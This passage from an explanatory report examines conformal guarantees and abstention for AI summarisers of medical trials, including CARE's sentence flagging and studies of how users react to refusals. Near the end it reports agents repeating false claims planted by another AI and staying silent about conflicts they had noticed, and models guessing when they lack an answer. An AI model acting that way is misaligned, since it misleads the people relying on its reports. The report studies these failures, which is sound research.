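The team then tested what happens when a conformal method relies on CheXbert. They used two methods that return sets of reports, Quach and colleagues' method and SCOPE-Gen, a more efficient one that two of the team had helped to develop. They calibrated both on the 196 studies that the radiologists had not read and checked the results on the 97 that they had. In calibration, a report counted as acceptable if its CheXbert score reached a cut-off, and the target was for 70% of the sets to contain an acceptable report.

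| Method | CheXbert cut-off | Reports per set | Sets with a report the radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-Gen | 0.4 | 4.7 to 5.0 | 67% to 68% |
| Quach and colleagues | 0.4 | 9.6 to 9.9 | 75% to 76% |
| SCOPE-Gen | 0.5 | 6.4 to 7.0 | 71% |
| Quach and colleagues | 0.5 | no valid set | |
| Either | 0.6 | no valid set | |

At the main cut-off of 0.4, the sets either fell just short of the target or held nearly all ten reports. The shortfall of two or three percentage points could be chance, since the standard error with 97 studies is nearly five points, so the study does not show that the bound failed badly. But CheXbert scores had no positive relation to the radiologists' judgements, so the sets probably came close to the target only because the cut-off happened to make them about the right size. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 took SCOPE-Gen from five reports per set to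 no valid set, and the CheXbert scores do not show which cut-off a radiologist would choose.

Calibrating on better labels, the radiologists' judgements, did not solve the problem. The more stable version of SCOPE-Gen reached 73%, but it needed an average of 8.6 reports per set. Quach and colleagues' method produced a valid set in at most 6 of 100 random splits. The generator was part of the problem, because even all ten reports together included an acceptable one for only 77% of the studies, and no method could have guaranteed more than that.

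The team tested only one generator on one public dataset. The 97 studies were those that the radiologists had time to finish, and the calibration sets in the random splits had only 77 studies each. They also did not test Gui and colleagues' method, which releases single reports and uses a different CheXbert rule.

A cautious summariser could safely use RobotReviewer's scores despite its errors. If RobotReviewer ranked summaries badly, the system would decline more often, but the bound would still hold. Labels need to be more accurate than scores, because if RobotReviewer supplied them, the bound would limit only how often its reading of a released summary differed from the meta-analysis. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) raises the same issue for systems that turn questions into database queries, where the reported risk also depends on how the developer labels answers as correct.

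It would be safer to have doctors read the calibration summaries and compare each verdict with the published meta-analysis. This seems feasible, since one doctor read 500 summaries for Wallace and colleagues. It would also account for wrong targets, at least on average. If the majority vote among trials often gives the wrong target, doctors will label some calibration summaries "wrong" even though they match the target, and the threshold will rise to compensate.

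### When new topics are more contested

Cases with known answers are often easier. A developer might calibrate on treatments with many good trials and then use the system on treatments that experts still argue about. If the summariser makes more mistakes on the disputed treatments, the calibration cases and the new cases are not exchangeable.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, works out how much damage this can do to the procedure that Gui and colleagues use. Suppose that a share p of the calibration outputs are wrong, a share r of the new outputs are wrong, and the wrong ones have the same spread of scores in both groups. With a limit of q, the false discovery rate in large samples can be as high as

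r × min(1, q/p)

If 20% of the calibration outputs are wrong and 80% of the new ones are, a promise of 10% can turn into nearly 40%.

The earlier example shows where the factor of four comes from. A p-value of 5/100 means that about 5% of calibration summaries are wrong and score this high. If 20% of calibration summaries are wrong, then a quarter of the wrong ones score this high. On the new topics, 80% of summaries are wrong and a quarter of those score this high, so 20% of all summaries are wrong and score this high, instead of 5%.

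One remedy is to compare each new summary only with the calibration summaries that are wrong. If 20 of the 99 are wrong and 4 of those score at least as high as the new one, its p-value becomes 5/21, or 0.24, instead of 0.05. The bound then holds whatever share of the new summaries are wrong, but the method becomes much less sensitive. In this example, no p-value can be below 1/21, so in a batch of 100 with a 10% limit, the system could release either no summaries or at least 48.

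This remedy still assumes that wrong summaries score no higher on the new topics than on the old ones. They may well score higher on contested topics, where the target and the generator are more likely to make the same mistake and so match. Choi constructs an extreme example with 999 wrong calibration outputs and 2,000 new outputs, 80% of which are wrong. If only 1.5% of the new wrong outputs get unusually high scores, and the right ones all score badly, the false discovery rate is at least 82% despite a nominal limit of 10%.

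A more reliable remedy is to draw a random sample of the new cases, have experts label them, and use only that sample for calibration. The old cases can still help to train the score predictor. Choi proves that calibrating on the new sample restores the bound even if both the share of wrong outputs and their scores have changed. The sample has to be random, because if experts labelled only the cases they found easy to judge, the calibration cases would again differ from the new cases as a whole.

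Bounding the error rate this way again reduces sensitivity. With 100 labelled cases and a 10% limit, a system considering 500 new summaries must release at least 50 or none. If 80% of the 500 are wrong, only about 100 are right, so to release any, the system would have to score a large share of the right summaries above almost all of the 400 wrong ones.

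## Alternatives to withholding the whole summary

When no candidate matches the expected aggregate, a cautious summariser still has the sources, the aggregate it calculated and several drafts that may be mostly accurate. It could explain why it declined, report the aggregate without a written summary, describe how the sources disagree, remove or flag the doubtful claims in a draft, or pass the case to a person.

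Each of the five small trials described earlier estimated an effect of 0.30 and fell short of significance, but their pooled effect is clearly significant. Suppose all five candidate summaries state that the treatment doesn't work, so the system has nothing to release.

### Silence and explained refusals

If the system returns a blank page, a doctor can't tell whether nobody has run a trial, the trials conflict or the software has failed. Some doctors will wrongly assume there is no evidence.

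An explanation helps only if it gives the real reason. A cautious summariser should tell the doctor that its drafts disagreed with the pooled result. Saying "the evidence is insufficient" would, in this case, be a false claim about the trials. The system that Abdaljalil and colleagues built for checking scientific claims makes a similar distinction. It treats "not enough information" as a verdict, alongside "supports" and "refutes", and can still decline to answer when its confidence in that verdict is low.

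Readers draw conclusions from a refusal, so the reason for it matters. AVA is a research assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports contain too little evidence, or conflicting evidence, it replies that it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. For *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of its users. Several took a refusal as a sign of a gap in the research, and one called it "half of the answer to what I am looking for". Another saw only a limitation of the system and would switch to Google if it often refused. Inferring a research gap is reasonable if AVA searched well and the World Bank has studied the topic. It would be a mistake to infer one when a summariser declined because its drafts were bad.

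Refusals are also unpopular. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with AI answers that were either right or deliberately wrong. For most participants, the AI also declined to answer some of the questions. People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong ones, then refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. A developer who tuned a summariser on user ratings could therefore end up teaching it to guess.

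When the AI refused to answer two of the 18 questions, explaining that it had insufficient or conflicting information raised participants' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. Most of the cautious summarisers in the medical test declined at a higher rate than four in 18. Refusing also did not lead participants to rate the AI's other answers as more accurate than those of an AI that never refused.

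Some people follow an adviser more when it is selective. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI's help. They told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, then replaced its advice on two decisions with "No advice available". On the last two decisions, self-rated experts in this group switched to the AI's recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for experts whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower with the selective AI (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Part of the experts' increase may have come from irritation with the AI that always advised, because on two decisions it recommended a different option even to people who had already chosen well.

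Wolczynski and colleagues withheld the advice at random, so the gaps were unrelated to the quality of the remaining advice. The experts still became more receptive. If doctors respond the same way, a summariser that declines no better than chance, as GPT-4 did in the medical test, could gain unwarranted trust.

### Reporting the aggregate without prose

For the five trials, the system could print just the pooled effect of 0.30, with its 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.48. The doctor would learn the main finding without the risk of a language model misstating it. A fixed template could add the number of trials and the outcome they measured.

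The target itself may be wrong, and this is more likely than usual when every candidate contradicts it. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, each candidate is right 70% of the time, and the measuring model makes no mistakes. The table shows how often the target is right when the system declines to answer.

| How often the target is right overall | Right when five independent candidates all disagree | Right when five identical candidates disagree |
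|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 63% |
| 99% | 59% | 98% |

If the candidates are independent and the target is right 80% of the time, five wrong drafts in a row are so rare that the target is more likely to be wrong. Publishing the target in those cases would mislead the reader 95% of the time. Real candidates resemble one another, so the target's true accuracy when no draft matches should lie between the two columns, but in every case it is below the target's usual accuracy.

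Reporting the aggregate instead of a summary is sensible when ordinary code has pooled effect sizes from the trials, but a bad idea when the aggregate is a majority vote. Printing each trial's result beside the aggregate would let a reader spot a trial the system had misread. Even a correct aggregate leaves out side effects, the kinds of patients studied and how far to trust the evidence.

### Describing the disagreement

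When sources really conflict, describing the conflict can be more useful than averaging the results. For trials, a table of separate results lets a doctor see what each study found. Cochrane uses similar structured reports when it can't pool results.

Any disagreement the system reports must be between the sources, not between its candidate summaries. If three candidates report an effect and two report none, the generator is inconsistent, but the trials may agree perfectly. The trials do agree in the five-trial case, so "results were mixed" would be false. Reporting how many trials were significant would be worse, because "none of the five trials found a significant effect" is true but could lead readers to the wrong conclusion.

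One of AVA's users suggested offering the nearest available evidence, such as findings from another region, along with questions to narrow the search. A medical summariser could do the same with trials of a similar drug. The reader would learn something if the evidence were clearly labelled as addressing a different question.

### Removing doubtful claims

A system can also keep the draft and cut only the claims it scores as least reliable. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split its own answers into small claims, score each one and drop those below a threshold. They used past cases to set the threshold so that all the remaining claims would be correct with a chosen probability. An answer about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace might lose the name of the farm but keep the state. Raising the threshold makes the answer vaguer, and a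 high enough threshold removes every claim, which amounts to declining to answer.

This raised the share of answers with no errors from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of long factual answers, from 78% to 93% on a set of search questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while most of the claims were kept.

The guarantee depends on counting an answer as correct if the reference text implies it. Any part of a correct answer is then also correct, so deleting a claim can never make a correct answer incorrect. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a text is factual exactly when each of its claims is.

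Removing claims can make an accurate aggregate summary misleading without violating the method's guarantee. Suppose a summary correctly states that three small trials found a benefit and two large trials found none. If the system is less sure of the second claim and deletes it, the remaining claim is still true, but the summary now suggests that the treatment works. The same thing happens if the system keeps "the drug reduces deaths" but drops "the certainty of this evidence is low". Running the match test again on the shortened text would catch some of these cases.

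### Flagging doubtful sentences

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system from Stanford University and Google DeepMind that leaves the draft intact and marks what a clinician should check. They call its two parts controllers.

The hallucination controller looks for sentences in the summary that the source doesn't support. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence five times, giving it 1 if it is supported, 0.5 if partly supported and 0 if unsupported. CARE flags the sentence if its average rating is at or below a threshold. CARE sets the threshold with the same formula as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, so that on average at most 15% of summaries contain an unflagged hallucination.

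The omission controller marks source sentences that are important but seem to be missing from the summary. Here the 15% limit applies to the average share of a document's omissions that remain unmarked, and CARE aims to meet it with 95% confidence. To be marked, a sentence must reach one threshold for importance and another for absence from the summary. CARE tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most lenient, and stops at the first pair it can't certify. It then uses the certified pair that marks the fewest sentences.

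The thresholds have to be set together because each extra condition removes some marks. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added an uncalibrated test for absence, the share of omissions left unmarked rose to between 19% and 50%.

The tests of CARE used summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-5 labelled the true errors. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

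| Documents | Summary sentences flagged | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Source sentences marked | Omissions left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 13.7% | 12.2% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Hospital stays | 13.5% | 12.5% | 62.0% | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24.4% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| Discharge notes | 22.6% | 12.8% | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 6.8% | 72.2% | 7.4% |

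Both controllers stayed within the limit on every dataset, but they leave the reader very different amounts to check. Hallucination flags cover a manageable 8% to 24% of the summary, although the published error rates imply that only about a fifth to a half of the flagged sentences lack support. In a summary of one man's heart failure visit, CARE flagged six of 33 sentences, two of which were unsupported. For the three sets of long documents, the omission controller marks 62% to 72% of the source, so reading only the marked text would save a clinician little time over reading the original.

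Newer summarisers can also require more flags. On the conversations, CARE had to flag 38% of sentences from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62% from GPT-5 to stay within the same limit. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported.

### Flagging compared with withholding

Bedi and colleagues also calibrated two rules that withhold whole summaries, with the same 15% limit on releasing a summary that contains a hallucination. One rule uses the lowest sentence score in the summary and the other uses the average. Depending on the rule and the dataset, they rejected 28% to 84% of summaries. Among summaries with no hallucination, the lowest-score rule rejected 6% to 73% and the average-score rule rejected 10% to 44%.

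The lowest-score rule was stricter than necessary. On hospital stays, only 3.0% of inputs led to a released summary with a hallucination, far below the 15% limit. The average-score rule is the fairer comparison because it came close to the limit on every dataset, but it still rejected 28% to 79% of summaries. One doubtful sentence in a long document can cause the whole draft to be withheld, which is wasteful when the error is small.

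Unlike withholding a summary, which can't mislead anyone, flagging it is safe only if the reader deals with the flags. Bedi and colleagues tested this in a small study. Three clinicians, all co-authors, carried out 75 reviews, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without, marking important omissions and editing the summaries.

The share of omissions marked by either the clinician or CARE rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, while reviews still took about 11 minutes. But that share includes omissions that CARE flagged and the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). One clinician accounts for much of the gain in the combined share, with a rise of 48 points (from 20% to 68%), compared with 14 and 22 points for the other two.

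The editing results are less encouraging. Clinicians corrected flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates (51% and 58%), and an automatic check found that editing removed about as many omissions without CARE as with it. CARE also raised about 25 omission flags per review, and fewer than one in five marked a true omission according to GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own marks agreed with those labels even less often, so the labels may be too strict. The study, which used an earlier version of CARE, gives stronger evidence that flags can help a reader see errors than that they improve the final summary.

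### False conclusions made of true sentences

Flagging a sentence works well when the error is a wrong dose or an invented follow-up visit, because the reader can compare the sentence with the source, correct it and keep the rest of the summary.

Checking individual sentences can miss a wrong overall conclusion. A summary of the five trials could accurately report that each found no significant effect, then add that no trial had shown the treatment to work. The hallucination controller would pass this summary because the sources support every sentence. The omission controller wouldn't flag anything either, because the missing fact is the pooled result, which appears in none of the trial reports. CARE's guarantees would hold, but the doctor would still reach the wrong conclusion. The match test would reject this summary if its target were the pooled result.

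If the summary had misled by ignoring unfavourable trials, the omission controller could mark the sentences that report them. But CARE marks these sentences in the same way as any other missing detail, so the reader would have to work out that they reverse the verdict. Abdaljalil and colleagues' system instead decides which conditions of a claim are critical and rejects the whole claim if any one of these is contradicted, however many other conditions are supported.

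A summariser could apply that idea by putting one prominent warning on the conclusion, such as "this summary reports no effect, but the pooled trials show one". No study described here tests whether readers would heed the warning. Until one does, it seems safer to withhold the prose and report a properly pooled result when the conclusion is wrong, and to use flags only for errors of detail.

### Passing the case to a person

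A human reviewer can judge whether the trials are comparable or notice that the target is wrong, which the system can't do. The main drawback is the time it takes. GPT-4 declined 45% of inputs in the medical test. At that rate, 1,000 inputs would leave 450 to review, which would take over 80 hours at the 11 minutes each that CARE's reviewers needed. The total would surely be higher, because CARE's reviewers were checking one patient's notes rather than weighing several trials.

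*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A reviewer who receives five confident drafts may therefore choose one even when the right answer is that nobody knows. Showing the trials and the pooled result first, and the rejected drafts only on request, might reduce this risk.

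Flags are less dependable when the reader is another AI agent, as is increasingly the case. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models collect document summaries from a second AI and planted a false headline claim in each summary. The models repeated the false claim about 40% of the time. Across all the tools in the study, they rarely warned the user of a conflict, even when their reasoning showed they had noticed one. Telling them to verify what they received reduced the problem, and labelling web search results as unreliable helped somewhat. The case for withholding a bad draft is therefore stronger when a summariser feeds other software than when its readers are doctors.

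### Letting the model decide for itself

All these responses rely on something outside the generator to detect the failure. Telling the model to decline when it is unsure would be simpler. One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and declining scores 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

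Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested abstention thresholds on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording had far more effect than the threshold. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

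Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by declining every question. Moon also trained a model to follow the stated threshold, but it was inconsistent at thresholds it hadn't seen, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop declining.

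An outside threshold is at least predictable, because raising it never makes the system answer more often. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert the reply into a probability, and applied the threshold to that probability. At 0.5, this did better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse than the line at 0.75.

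Models may have more information about their limits than their answers show. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models on questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary context. Internal signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that favour declining often act too late to reverse the effect of earlier parts that favour answering. A small separate classifier that read these signals made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the model did. This supports using a separate check, although this one requires access to the model's internals.

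Even leading models still guess often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. In September 2026 this rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily know much, since the lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

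These figures concern factual questions, where the model either has learned the answer or hasn't. A summariser is given the trials and typically errs by weighing them wrongly. In the five-trial case, no fact is missing and the question looks answerable, so even a model that judged the limits of its knowledge perfectly might not decline, although pooling the results would still reveal the error.
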